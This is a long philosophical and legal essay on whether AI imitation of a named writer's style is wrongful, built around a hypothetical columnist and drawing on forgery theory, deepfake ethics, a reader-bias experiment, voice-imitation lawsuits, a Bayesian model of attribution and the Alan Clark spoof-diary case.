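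The error also grew over time. Dutton observes that each accepted fake made the next one more plausible, and that the later ones showed more and more of van Meegeren's own style, until they were "poor van Meegerens and execrable Vermeers". Removing the fakes doesn't immediately correct the error, since people must also work out which of their beliefs about the genuine pictures came from the fakes. Irvin thinks that studying exposed forgeries is the best way to do this.

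The same thing could happen to a columnist, and faster. If forty machine-written columns circulate as Marsh's, and the model overuses lists because they are easy to imitate, readers may come to see lists as typical of her. If her next real column contains none, it will seem unlike her. Anyone who then fine-tunes a model on her real and fake columns together will also train it on the fakes' habits. According to Irvin, a more skilful forgery goes undetected for longer but may distort less, because it has fewer foreign traits to pass on. A near-perfect imitation of Marsh might therefore do little harm to readers' sense of her prose, but it could still do a good deal of harm to their sense of what she has noticed and thought about.

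### Machine work that passes as human work

The harm Irvin describes arises only when readers credit the imitation to the person imitated. Dutton's account also covers cases where they don't. For example, a newspaper might run a competition for the best imitation of Ada Marsh, so everyone knows that the entries are imitations. If a reader wins by submitting the model's pool column under his own name, the judges wrongly credit him with writing it.

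In August 2022, Jason Allen won a $300 first prize for amateur digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made using Midjourney, an AI image generator. He had accurately signed the work "Jason M Allen via Midjourney", but the judges evidently didn't learn from this that he had used AI. Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, considers whether Allen misrepresented his achievement in Dutton's sense and finds the charge debatable. Allen had broken no rule, and the judges agreed that they would have given him the prize anyway.

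Cross thinks critics have hardly asked what the artist has actually done, which Dutton considers the fundamental question. Allen says he spent hours refining his prompt. He also edited the image in Photoshop. The US Copyright Office decided in 2023 that typing a prompt did not make him the author of the Midjourney image. Cross describes two ways of working with a model. In the first, the user's aim is to make a picture, and the user resembles a photographer or an artist who delegates the painting to studio assistants. (Jeff Koons, who relies entirely on assistants for technical skill, calls himself the "idea person".) In the second, the user is exploring how the model represents the world, and the pictures record the exploration. The artist Sofia Crespo, for example, had an image generator depict endangered species. Its version of the Taurus gudgeon, a small Turkish fish, didn't look like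 a fish at all, because almost no pictures of the species exist online for a model to learn from.

The person who requested the pool column may likewise want to see what the model has learned about Marsh. The column misrepresents nothing as a record of that, but entering it in the competition invites credit for sentences the entrant didn't write.

Readers can be wrong about effort as well as skill. The philosopher Kendall Walton, commenting on a draft of Dutton's paper, compared the speeded-up piano recording to the Grand Canyon as seen by someone who believes God made it. If God is all-powerful, making a canyon is hardly an achievement, and the recording is likewise "too easy to be impressive". The same could be said of a column that took one line of typing. Readers can also be wrong about experience, since they will assume that somebody really did learn to swim in that pool in 1974 if the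 column mentions it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a worry close to this one about mistaken experience, though he was not writing about art. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* excerpts at length, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to ban both making them and passing them along. Even if people learn to expose the fakes, he wrote, the damage to trust will be enormous, and democracy depends on citizens not being misled or manipulated on a large scale. The journalist Tom Chatfield, quoted in jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026), says the reason is that such systems threaten how people collectively judge one another's claims, experiences and actions. The comparison with money is apt because forged banknotes also harm people who never receive one, by making them doubt genuine notes. Philosophical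 Disquisitions' *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* suggests that Dennett's unease came partly from DigiDan, a chatbot trained on his own writings.

Readers of Daily Nous objected that Dennett had little ground for calling anything counterfeit. On his own theory, a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict what it will do, and that may be true of a chatbot. Another reader replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person. This answers the objection, and it also applies to the pool column. Even if the model in some sense believes that the town should sell, no person who swam there or will have to face the neighbours is vouching for the column.

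Dennett called for "horrific penalties" for disabling the watermarks that would reveal machine output. Three years later, Marcus argued in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans* that the case for a ban had grown stronger. That case is strongest against machines that pose as particular people, with names and life stories, and weaker against an unsigned paragraph, which invents no one. Newspapers already provide examples of both. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes one outlet, Argonaut, whose reporters were all AI personas. The same study checked 200 AI-flagged articles from different newspapers and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI.

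### Whether origin matters to readers

Hiding how a text was made matters little unless readers care, and some people plainly do. In the interviews reported in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), one artist said that undisclosed use of AI was becoming "more and more like deception", and another thought that people who hadn't done all the work should probably mention it. But these artists had a stake in the matter, and people's stated principles don't always match how they read.

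Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, measured the effect on readers. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took thirty of the versions in English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and a science-fiction version, and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in each style from a one-line instruction. Then 556 people and 13 AI models picked which passage in a pair better matched the named style. One group saw no labels, a second saw true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau" or "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and a third saw the labels swapped.

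| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models' choices of GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The bias, which is the difference between the last two rows, is 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models. Without labels, people slightly preferred the machine's version. In a second study, in which 14 models judged one another's work, the bias was 25.8 points. The reasons the models gave for their choices also changed with the labels. One model, shown the true labels, praised the heavy phonetic spelling of the Cockney translation as a deep commitment to the accent. When the labels were swapped, other models called the same spelling caricatured or nearly incomprehensible.

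So beliefs about origin do change how people judge identical words, but it is less clear that they should have done so here. The participants were judging which passage better matched a style, and who wrote a passage has no bearing on whether it is good Cockney, so the label could only mislead them. Dutton's theory doesn't predict or justify the effect, because he claims that origin matters to how much someone achieved, and nobody asked the participants how impressive the passages were.

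One exercise supports the suspicion that people use the label when they can't easily check for themselves. The task was to write a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", and GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. When the label wrongly credited the text to a human, the models chose it much more often, while people chose it less often (6 of 33, against 12 of 31 with the true label). The groups are too small to read much into the size of that drop, but the human label didn't make people more likely to choose a text that visibly broke the rule.

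The labels are also a problem because they set a celebrated author against a piece of software. Haverals and Martin recognised this and got the same pattern when they repeated the test with neutral wording, but they ran those repeats only on models. Some of the 13.7 points may therefore reflect respect for Queneau rather than for humans in general.

Other experiments they cite asked questions whose answers could reasonably depend on who or what wrote the text. Readers rated identical articles as less competent and less trustworthy when they were labeled as machine-written. A reader who trusts a machine's account of a council meeting less may be reasoning that no reporter attended the meeting.

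Whether readers have a good reason to care how a text was made, or only a bias, sometimes matters for honesty. Anyone who puts a human name on machine text to make it more popular deceives readers, even if their preference for human writing is silly. The distinction matters more when someone uses a model and says nothing about it. Many nineteenth-century readers cared whether a novelist was a woman, and it would be odd to say that women writers owed them the information. Someone who used a model could likewise say that keeping quiet only protects good work from prejudice. To answer that, defenders of the view have to explain why readers may fairly count on this fact about a text's origin.

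### Spelling checkers and ghostwriters

One objection to this view is that if hidden help is dishonest, most published work is dishonest, and it seems arbitrary to start complaining when the help comes from a language model. Nobody expects a columnist to disclose using a spell checker, hardly anyone expects a minister to credit the speechwriter, and painters have used assistants since the Renaissance.

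The best reply is that the duty to disclose depends on what the audience is relying on. Using a spelling checker is harmless when writing a column but is cheating in a spelling test, because only the test is meant to show how well someone can spell. People listening to a minister rely on the minister to stand by the policy, not to have written the sentences. A machine-written weather report doesn't mislead readers about anything they need to know, as long as the forecast is right. A machine-written letter of condolence may mislead even if everything in it is true, because much of its value to the recipient is that a friend sat down and found the words.

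This also answers the argument from prejudice. Whether anyone went to the pool matters when a column is presented as local observation, but a novelist's sex is irrelevant to what the novel offers. Participants in the style-matching experiment likewise had no good reason to rely on the label.

What audiences rely on can change. Dutton accepted that speeded-up recordings might one day be normal, with listeners praising the engineers for their tempo work, and he didn't object so long as listeners knew the recordings had been speeded up. A practice can't become an understood convention while the people who follow it keep it secret, so newspapers that almost never disclose their use of AI can't yet appeal to one. The newspaper study makes a similar point about articles that mix human and machine writing. Readers might not mind light machine editing, but they can't decide that unless they know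 about it.

The reply leaves a practical difficulty because one text can have several audiences. Some readers of a humorous column only want to laugh, while others are deciding how to vote on the pool. A writer can't know who will read a piece, but can usually tell what it gives readers reason to rely on.

### The verdict on the four settings

The column in setting A misrepresents nothing, because the user requested it and knows how it was made. Even a line about learning to swim in 1974 is part of the performance. The model would misrepresent itself if it added, outside the column, that it had spent the afternoon at the pool.

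This view departs from the first one in Setting B, because readers' mistaken assumption that the parodist is human can count against the label. On a site where people want a quick laugh, that mistake matters little. In a competition, or in a column by someone whom readers follow for their ear for style, the mistake concerns the main thing readers came for, so the label should mention the AI.

Setting C misleads readers whether or not they think of Marsh. Readers who think of her will credit her with work she didn't do and will read her real columns a little differently afterwards, but even the others will suppose that a person looked into the sale and formed an opinion. Someone who holds this view can therefore condemn C without first deciding whether a blank byline counts as a signature, a question that is hard to settle under the first view.

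Setting D has all these faults, but the view doesn't fully explain what is wrong with it. Suppose a rival columnist, as good as Marsh, had spent a week at the pool and published a column about it under Marsh's byline. Readers would hardly misjudge the achievement, as with Dutton's Keats and Shelley, but the byline would still be a lie. Marsh, who may be very fond of the pool, would have the same complaint against her rival as against the machine.

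## The view that a person's manner and voice are theirs to lend

A third view of wrongful imitation holds that a person's manner and voice belong to them in roughly the way a signature does, so other people need permission to use them. On this view, the main complaint against the rival who used Marsh's byline is that nobody asked her, even if the column was excellent. If the view is right, an imitation can wrong Marsh even when every reader knows from a label that she had nothing to do with it.

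Philosophers developed the view mainly to explain what is wrong with deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic recordings of real people. It is strongest when applied to faces and voices, as in deepfakes, and weaker when applied to sentences.

### Wrongs that a label leaves in place

De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object, whether viewers are deceived, and what the maker intended. A label addresses only the deception, which may not be enough for pornographic deepfakes. One woman who found her face in such a video described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" A caption reading "fake" would make that clear to viewers, but her face would still be in the video.

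De Ruiter argues that other people recognise us by our faces and voices, and that we use them to show others who we are. Whoever makes a realistic fake takes over part of that process. De Ruiter calls this "persona plagiarism", a term from two researchers who studied deepfakes in elections. It reverses ordinary plagiarism, because the maker of a deepfake presents their own words as someone else's by using that person's face or voice.

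On this account, an imitation can be wrong even if the person imitated consents to it. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician who agrees to a fake recording of himself making inflammatory statements about a minority. The recording is clearly recognisable as fake so that he can disown it. He has consented and nobody is fooled, but the recording is still meant to stir up ethnic tension.

Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, argues that making a deepfake can wrong someone even if nobody else ever sees it. Kirkpatrick compares this to forging a cheque. Suppose A owes B £50 and means to pay, but B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for £50. The sum is right, but B has taken over a decision that was A's to make. Similarly, a deepfake makes someone appear to act when they haven't chosen to. Kirkpatrick holds that a disclaimer doesn't repair this, just as admitting to a forgery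 doesn't make it acceptable.

The comparison with a forged cheque seems weaker than Kirkpatrick needs. B passes the cheque off as authorised by A, which is why admitting the forgery afterwards doesn't help. If B had printed "specimen, not signed by A" across it from the start, it would hardly be a forgery, and a labelled imitation is more like the specimen. In the pornographic case, the wrong that remains despite the label may come from the sexual use of someone's likeness rather than from software copying it. Kirkpatrick accepts that some people won't share the intuition about private deepfakes and calls the disagreement a stalemate.

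Kirkpatrick also explains why people may paint a celebrity from a photograph, or draw a cruel cartoon of a politician, without asking. Painters and cartoonists depict their subjects, using their own skill to interpret what they see, on this account. A deepfake instead simulates its subject, because the software uses data from the person's face or voice as raw material for a new performance. By this test, a human parodist who writes like Marsh only depicts her. A model fine-tuned on twenty years of her columns is harder to classify. It uses her work as raw material, but the result contains neither her face nor her voice, and the right that Kirkpatrick defends covers biometric features, meaning bodily ones that identify a person. So this argument that labels aren't enough would need a further step to apply to prose.

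### Permission and its limits

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm discuss "digital duplicates", which are partial and at least semi-autonomous recreations of real people. A chatbot that writes like its original can be one. They propose that creating and using a duplicate is permissible if five conditions hold:

- the person copied gives informed consent, and can withdraw it later;
- the duplicate does at least some good;
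- people who deal with it know what it is;
- somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm;
- the situation doesn't call for the real person.

They illustrate the last condition with someone who is too busy to talk to their spouse in the evenings and sends a duplicate instead. They think DigiDan, the chatbot trained on Dennett's writings, meets all five conditions, since Dennett agreed to it and the researchers were open about what it was.

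Danaher and Nyholm treat consent and openness as separate conditions, so a notice reading "this is not Ada Marsh" doesn't meet the requirement for consent. But they claim only that a duplicate is permissible if it meets all five conditions, not that it must be wrong if it misses one. Their list alone therefore doesn't show that an imitation Marsh never approved is wrong.

Some people who hold this view resist making an exception for private fun. They accept that you may pin a picture of your boss to a door and throw darts at it, but they argue that an AI duplicate of your boss requires much more personal data and may not stay private, because digital files are easy to copy.

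One imitation column about a swimming pool hardly duplicates Ada Marsh, but a "Chat with Ada" service that answered readers' questions in her manner every day would come close. Launching it without asking her would be odd, even with a prominent notice that it was an AI.

### New works by dead artists

Zhang argues in *Preservation vs. Fabrication* that, because dead artists can't be asked, AI may help carry out what they verifiably intended but must never invent intentions for them. Zhang approves of the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam using AI to reconstruct the strips cut off Rembrandt's *The Night Watch* in 1715 to fit it into a smaller space. The museum worked from a scan of the surviving picture and a copy that Gerrit Lundens had painted before the cut. But Zhang objects to someone using AI to fill the blank space in Keith Haring's *Unfinished Painting* with more Haring-style figures, and says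 the addition destroyed the work's value. Haring had deliberately left most of the canvas blank, near the end of his life, as a statement about the lives AIDS was cutting short.

Zhang calls new works of this sort fabrications, but the word covers both deception and disrespect. A generated "Haring" that a dealer sells as a rediscovery deceives buyers about its origin, as van Meegeren's fake Vermeers did. The public objected to the completed painting because they thought it disrespected Haring. They knew that AI had completed it, so deception can't have been their complaint.

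Zhang requires the artist's explicit advance consent, permanent labelling, and faithfulness to what the artist intended. Read strictly, this rule would forbid new works even if the artist had left written permission for them, which fits badly with the idea that people may lend their manner. Zhang states the rule only for AI, but the reason behind it would also count against Radu Albala, who had to invent whatever Caragiale hadn't written.

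Another proposal, from De Ruiter, is to let the next of kin decide on the dead person's behalf. Salvador Dalí left no surviving relatives, so the Dalí Foundation authorised the synthetic Dalí that greets visitors to a museum in Florida. The actor Robin Williams decided for himself in his will, which bars commercial use of his voice and image until 25 years after his death. Danaher and Nyholm suggest a waiting period modelled on copyright, perhaps 70 years, after which anyone could make a duplicate.

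The law varies as much as the proposals. Zhang contrasts France, where an author's "moral rights" to defend their name and the integrity of their work last forever, with the United States, where federal moral rights end when the artist dies. California now restricts digital replicas of dead people in films and sound recordings, but exempts parody, criticism and news.

### Wrong credit and missing credit

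The South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died in October 2022. Three days later, a French developer known as 5you released an AI model trained on Kim's drawings and asked users to credit 5you. Kim's fans were furious, and the developer received death threats.

To explain what 5you had taken, Geddes, in *The New Art Forgers*, distinguishes two harms. Misattribution happens when people credit the model's pictures to Gi. Non-attribution happens when the pictures circulate under the user's name, or under nobody's, and viewers who have never heard of Gi suppose that the style began with 5you or with whoever typed the prompt. Geddes finds that US law protects artists against only the first:

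| Who gets the credit | Harm to the artist | Existing remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The artist imitated | Misattribution | False advertising, false endorsement, passing off |
| The model's user | Non-attribution | None |
| Nobody | Non-attribution | None |

The gap dates largely from *Dastar*, a 2003 Supreme Court decision that made it very hard to sue someone for presenting your work as theirs. The case concerned a company that had copied and edited a television series and sold it as its own. Other laws don't fill the gap. The federal right of attribution for visual artists covers paintings, drawings, prints and sculptures only in signed editions of 200 or fewer. A separate rule against removing an author's name applies to copies of a work, so it doesn't cover a new picture that a model makes in the author's style.

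Even where a person is protected, the protection can be hard to enforce. The author Jane Friedman found books on Amazon that she hadn't written but that carried her name and imitated her style. Amazon declined to remove them because she had no trademark in her name, and took them down only after she went to the press.

Geddes would leave *Dastar* in place, because a general duty to credit sources would be unworkable, and proposes a narrower duty to disclose, in the metadata of AI outputs, which copyrighted works the model was trained on. That duty would suit 5you's model, because it was trained on one man's portfolio. It would be less useful for a general model trained on millions of works, because such a long list would give each author little credit. Geddes also notes that many platforms automatically strip metadata from files, and they would presumably strip the disclosure too.

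Failing to credit an artist can mislead viewers. Someone who thinks 5you's customers invented Kim Jung Gi's style misjudges an achievement, which is the fault Dutton found in forgeries. If every picture had a visible caption saying that a model made it in Gi's style, little of either harm Geddes describes would remain, but Gi's family could still think that three days after his death was too soon and that 5you should have asked.

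### Why a voice is different

In the 1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her agent refused. The agency had permission to use the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers and told her to sound as much like the record as possible. People who heard the commercial told Midler they had thought it was her. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court wrote that "a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face" and ruled that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product is a wrong under California law.

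Four years later the same court decided *Waits v. Frito-Lay*. Tom Waits refuses on principle to make commercials. An agency advertising corn chips hired Stephen Carter, who had spent ten years perfecting an imitation of Waits. A lawyer the agency consulted thought a lawsuit would fail because the law doesn't protect a singer's style. Waits sued over his voice rather than his style and won more than $2 million.

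The courts' distinction makes sense. A voice depends partly on the shape of a person's throat and mouth, and we can often recognise a friend on the telephone from a few words. Prose is easier to share, because writers choose it, revise it, learn it from one another and let editors change it. Geddes thinks that few readers would mistake an AI-generated novel in Stephen King's style for a real one, because they would attribute its features to horror fiction in general. This is a guess, but it seems reasonable for novels full of the genre's standard devices. Geddes concludes that imitating a voice raises questions of privacy and identity that crediting the person can't settle, so the law should require permission for it.

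The Midler and Waits rulings support this third view less than they first seem to. Listeners took the imitators for the stars, so the rulings don't show that a clearly labelled imitation would also have been wrong. Carter and the backing singer also used their own voices and skill, not a machine, which looks like depiction on Kirkpatrick's account. If the agencies still wronged Midler and Waits, the wrong doesn't depend on simulation by software. A simpler explanation is that the agencies made the two singers appear to sell things they had refused to sell.

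A lawsuit over AI music may test the view more directly. *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* (Houghton, September 2026) reported that the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians had sued Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. The major record labels had sued AI companies for copying recordings, but Isbell's group relies on the right of publicity, state laws that let people control commercial uses of their name, likeness and, in some states, voice.

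The musicians allege that Suno, without their consent, captured and stored "voiceprints", which measure features such as pitch, resonance and breathing. They also allege that an artist's name works as a "retrieval key" for the voiceprints. According to the complaint, a prompt containing Isbell's name produced "Paper Bell", a song with his "characteristic clear male vocals and country twang". Suno replies that it exists to help people make original music and that it blocks prompts containing artists' names. The musicians say users can easily get around the block.

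Many singers have a clear male voice and a country twang, so that description alone wouldn't identify Isbell. The musicians will need evidence that the song sounds like him in particular. If the claim of another plaintiff, the jazz saxophonist Eduardo Calle, concerns the sound of his playing, the court may have to decide whether a way of playing is more like a voice or more like a prose style.

The case is at an early stage. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes it as a proposed class action in Massachusetts federal court, so the four musicians still need a judge's approval to sue on behalf of many others.

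### The case for leaving manners free

Copyright protects the particular expression in a work, not ideas or methods. Geddes cites a court's example in which Picasso could hold the copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women, but any artist may paint three women in the Cubist manner without substantially copying his portrait. The general rule is that nobody owns a style, although US courts have sometimes taken style into account when the imitator also copied the subject.

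There are good reasons for the rule. Artists learn by imitating, as Reece's music students do with Palestrina, and Marsh presumably learned her lists the same way. Geddes adds that artists also imitate to pay tribute and to show which creative community they belong to. It would also be hard to work out who owned which style. In 1992 a New York court protected the distinctive look of pictures by the Israeli artist Tarkay. The legal scholar Jane Ginsburg found the decision troubling, partly because his style looked like "a Matisse crossed with a Modigliani". If styles had owners, Tarkay might have needed permission from both painters' estates.

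Parody would suffer most, since the people who most deserve mockery are the least likely to agree to it. Marsh herself couldn't reproduce a mayor's pompous way of talking without the mayor's consent. Defenders of the third view mostly see this problem. Kirkpatrick exempts satirical drawings, and de Ruiter says that people have no right to full control over how others represent them. But by making these exemptions, both concede that using someone's manner without permission isn't always wrong.

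Defenders can answer that the old freedom depended on imitation being difficult. Geddes draws on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who pointed out that practical obstacles often protect people without anyone noticing until a new technology removes them. Few people could do what van Meegeren did. Geddes reproduces a comparison in which a Studio Ghibli image took fifteen months to complete and a ChatGPT lookalike took 30 seconds. Artists may therefore have had an interest worth protecting even when the law didn't protect it, because they rarely needed the help.

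Geddes makes a fair point about the law's history, but it doesn't justify requiring consent for every imitation, and Geddes also opposes a ban on imitating style. The case for freedom seems stronger for prose than for cloned voices in advertisements or sexual deepfakes, where art loses very little if people have to ask first. Giving Marsh a veto over sentences that sound like hers, however, would burden every young columnist who admires her and would give her little that honest labels couldn't.

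### Deception, unfairness and lost work

People who object to an imitation of Marsh may mean that it deceives readers, that it is unfair to her, or that it takes work away from her. These objections are easy to confuse because all three could apply in Setting D, but each can apply without the others.

Suppose Marsh wants a year off. For a generous fee, she lets the newspaper run machine-written columns under her byline, and she approves each one. This deceives her readers about who wrote them, but it isn't unfair to Marsh, and she has lost no work she wanted.

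Suppose a betting company clones Marsh's voice for an advertisement that opens with "This is an AI imitation. Ada Marsh has not endorsed us." Nobody is misled. Marsh has never done advertisements, so she loses no income, and her column is as popular as ever. She can still reasonably object to hearing her voice read out the odds on a horse race. Kirkpatrick would say that the company has usurped her authority over her own voice. Even someone who finds that description too grand can agree that the company should have asked her permission.

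Marsh could lose work to a cheaper, funnier rival with a different style, or to openly machine-written columns in nobody's manner. Neither would involve deception or any use of Marsh's identity. In 2025 the US Copyright Office worried that thousands of AI-generated romance novels could reduce sales of the human-written ones in the models' training data, and a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, reasoned similarly about books on the same topics or in the same genres. Geddes objects that infringement would then depend on whether a new work competes with an old one, instead of whether it copies the old one's expression. Readers who buy an honestly labelled novel because it is cheap haven't been deceived, whatever the right answer for copyright.

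Much of what this view condemns is therefore not deception. The view is still relevant to honesty, because readers who know that Marsh didn't write the pool column may form a false belief about her opinions. The other two views have trouble explaining why she in particular should mind. On this view, she should mind because she should get to decide what she argues for in public.

### The verdict on the four settings

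Setting A is the hardest to condemn on this view. The user asked for prose, so Kirkpatrick's right doesn't apply, and a private reply doesn't take any decision away from Marsh. The verdict might change if the user asked to hear the column in her voice. Kirkpatrick would then object even if nobody else heard it, while someone unpersuaded by the cheque would want to know what the recording was for.

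A strict version of the view would require Marsh's consent for setting B, but almost nobody defends it. The usual exemption for parody covers the column if it mocks her. If it reproduces her manner every week under the heading "in the style of Ada Marsh", readers aren't misled about who wrote it, but she has a better claim that someone is benefiting from her reputation. The label should also state that the opinions aren't hers.

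In setting C, the column makes Marsh appear to take one side of a local argument without her knowledge. She has grounds for complaint even if every reader who believes she wrote it thinks it is one of her best columns.

The view explains Marsh's own grievance in setting D better than its rivals do. Whoever added the byline used her name to vouch for something without her agreement, much as B did with the cheque. Her permission would remove that grievance, but the readers, who gave no permission, would still see a false byline.

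## Can style alone make people believe that a named person wrote or spoke?

The verdicts on setting C all depended on the assumption that regular readers would credit the unsigned pool column to Ada Marsh. They might not, because the model's imitation could be poor, or so many people could be writing in lists that nobody thinks of Marsh. Few readers would then be wrong about the author, and the complaint about her name would mostly no longer apply. So it matters how good the imitations are, and how much evidence of authorship even a perfect resemblance in style provides.

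### Why a manner points to a person

Jenefer Robinson explains in *Artistic style* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) that the philosopher Richard Wollheim saw the style of a period or school as a category historians invented to organise what they know. He thought a single artist's style has "psychological reality", meaning that something in the artist keeps producing the same features. For a painter, that includes learned habits of the hand.

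This is why a reader can treat style as evidence. Marsh's habits produce the lists and the sudden stops, so anyone who finds them in an unsigned column has some reason to suspect that Marsh wrote it. Giombini (2019), in *Perceiving Authenticity*, makes a related point about art. Nobody can see an object's origin from its surface alone, but people who recognise its style can perceive something of its history.

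Wollheim wrote only about pictures, but Robinson extends his idea to the other arts by treating style as a way of doing something that expresses the maker's character, attitudes and sensibility. Marsh's lists would then be part of her style because they express her habit of noticing everything and her impatience with most of it. If she also always types two spaces after a full stop, that isn't part of her style, because it expresses nothing. But any habit that she has and most other people lack can help identify her as the author. The two spaces might identify her better than the lists do, because an imitator who is busy with the lists won't think of them.

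Robinson herself raised a well-known problem with linking style to character. *Artistic Style as the Expression of Ideals* (Hopkins and Riggle, 2021) recounts the example of Tolstoy, who was arguably querulous and intolerant, although the personality that comes across in *Anna Karenina* is compassionate. Robinson answered that a style expresses the personality that seems to lie behind the work, whether or not the author had it. Hopkins and Riggle object that a merely implied personality isn't psychologically real, and that Robinson has therefore given up the part of Wollheim's idea that she wanted to keep. They prefer to say that a style expresses the ideals an artist has for her work, such as making it bold or calming.

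This dispute makes little difference to identification. A compassionate narrator could be a good clue that Tolstoy wrote a text if he regularly wrote that way and few others did, whatever he was like in person. The dispute matters more for what readers believe about Marsh. Readers who sense a rude, observant, impatient woman behind the pool column are responding to a personality implied by the writing. The model can create that impression even though nobody with that personality wrote the column, and Marsh may not be like that when she isn't writing either.

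Hopkins and Riggle also distinguish what puts a work in a certain style from what makes that style Marsh's. The style is hers because she developed it, but a column is in that style mainly because it has the right features, so somebody else can write one. Robinson describes a stricter view, on which a forgery can't have style because style is a genuine expression of the artist's self and a forger deliberately imitates someone else's. On that view, the pool column only looks as if it has a style. This may be right about art, but readers can judge the column only by how it looks.

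### How much a match is worth

Some invented numbers show how strong the evidence is. Suppose the site in setting C publishes 1,000 unsigned columns in a year, and Marsh writes 100 of them. Her recognisable style appears in 80 of the 100, since even Marsh has off days. It also appears by chance in 4% of the 900 columns that other people write, which makes 36. Altogether 116 columns match her style, and 80 of those are hers. A reader who credits her with every match will be right about 69% of the time. The same calculation, using Bayes' theorem, is:

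P(Marsh wrote it, given a match) = (0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.04) ≈ 0.69

Now suppose that imitating Marsh becomes easy and popular, and 40% of the other columns match her style. There are then 360 imitations and 80 real columns, so the chance that a matching column is hers falls to 80 in 440, or 0.18. The table shows two other cases.

| Share of the site's unsigned columns that Marsh writes | Share of other people's columns that match her style | Chance that a matching column is hers |
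|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.02 |

A modest number of imitations is enough to spoil the evidence. Once the 4% rises to about 9%, a matching column is as likely to be someone else's as hers.

Readers who realise that 40% of the other columns now sound like Marsh will stop attributing columns to her on style alone. Those who still rely on the old figure will feel about 69% sure that she wrote a column that sounds like hers, when they should feel 18% sure. Until they learn the new figure, anyone who wants to pass off a column as hers can exploit their overconfidence.

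But the same 0.18 applies to the 80 columns that Marsh did write. A well-informed reader who finds one of them unsigned should now think that somebody else probably wrote it. This reader can no longer recognise Marsh by her prose, although she hasn't changed how she writes and the reader hasn't been deceived. A campaign to make the public more sceptical would therefore protect readers from false columns partly by making them doubt real ones. Marsh would have to start signing her work in a way that imitators can't easily copy.

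The last row is for a site that has almost no connection with Marsh. If she writes only one in a thousand of its unsigned columns, a column that matches her style has only about a 2% chance of being hers, even before anyone floods the site with imitations. The match is still good evidence in one sense, because the style is twenty times as common in her columns as in other people's, but the chance was so small to begin with that it remains small. On such a site, style alone shouldn't persuade anybody that Marsh wrote the column.

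This calculation shows what readers would be justified in believing, but real readers don't do it. Some may recognise the lists, think "that's Marsh" and never ask whether she writes for the site. Readers who do this will attribute columns to her too often. The calculation also treats the style as either present or absent, though a column can sound a bit like Marsh. Some of the best-known evidence of how people actually respond comes from a lawsuit.

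### Alan Clark's secret diary

Alan Clark was a Conservative politician and historian whose diaries, published in 1993, were famously frank about his affairs and his colleagues. They sold 60,000 copies in hardback and 150,000 in paperback, according to The Irish Times' *Clark wins case over spoof diary using his name*. In March 1997 London's *Evening Standard* began running a weekly parody of them by the journalist Peter Bradshaw.

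O'Hanlon (1998), in *Law report*, describes the layout. The heading was "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", which became "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary" after the general election. A photograph of Clark appeared next to it. Each week, a standfirst (the short introduction above a newspaper article) appeared under the heading and gave a sentence or two about Clark. It then named the real author, Bradshaw, in capitals and explained that he was imagining how Clark might have recorded events.

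The parody also used real places, dates and movements from Clark's life. In May Clark met the editor, Max Hastings, at the Chelsea Flower Show and asked him to stop the column. Hastings refused, saying that it was "the most popular thing in the newspaper".

Clark sued under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which gives people a right not to have others' work falsely attributed to them. He also sued for passing off, a claim that businesses normally bring when a rival sells its own goods as theirs. He told the judge that he wasn't trying to prevent parodies of his diaries and only wanted the newspaper to make clear that he hadn't written them. According to The Independent, his barrister argued that the title and the photograph together amounted to a false attribution. The newspaper he was suing replied that the column was so "whimsical and ludicrous" that it misled no ordinary person,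 and suggested that Clark was suing out of vanity.

Mr Justice Lightman asked whether a substantial body of *Evening Standard* readers had been, or were likely to be, misled about the author "more than momentarily and inconsequentially". For passing off, Clark also had to show that this had damaged him or probably would. The test concerns the newspaper's actual readers. Marks (1998) reports in *Clark scores a victory but strikes a blow* that the judge did not consider the *Standard* a "heavy or serious newspaper" and thought people were likely to skim it. It was no defence that a more careful reader would have noticed the standfirst.

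The two claims also had different tests for an ambiguous page. According to the case summary *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, passing off required only that one of the page's reasonable meanings would mislead a substantial number of people. For the statutory claim, the court had to settle on a single meaning.

Clark won both claims. The judge found that the page gave conflicting messages about who wrote it. The design of the heading exploited Clark's fame, and the standfirst did too little to correct the impression that he was the author. The newspaper had "succeeded too well in making the articles look real". The judge ordered the newspaper to stop publishing the parodies in that form and to pay Clark's costs, and he allowed an inquiry into damages. The newspaper's lawyers expected legal costs of about £250,000.

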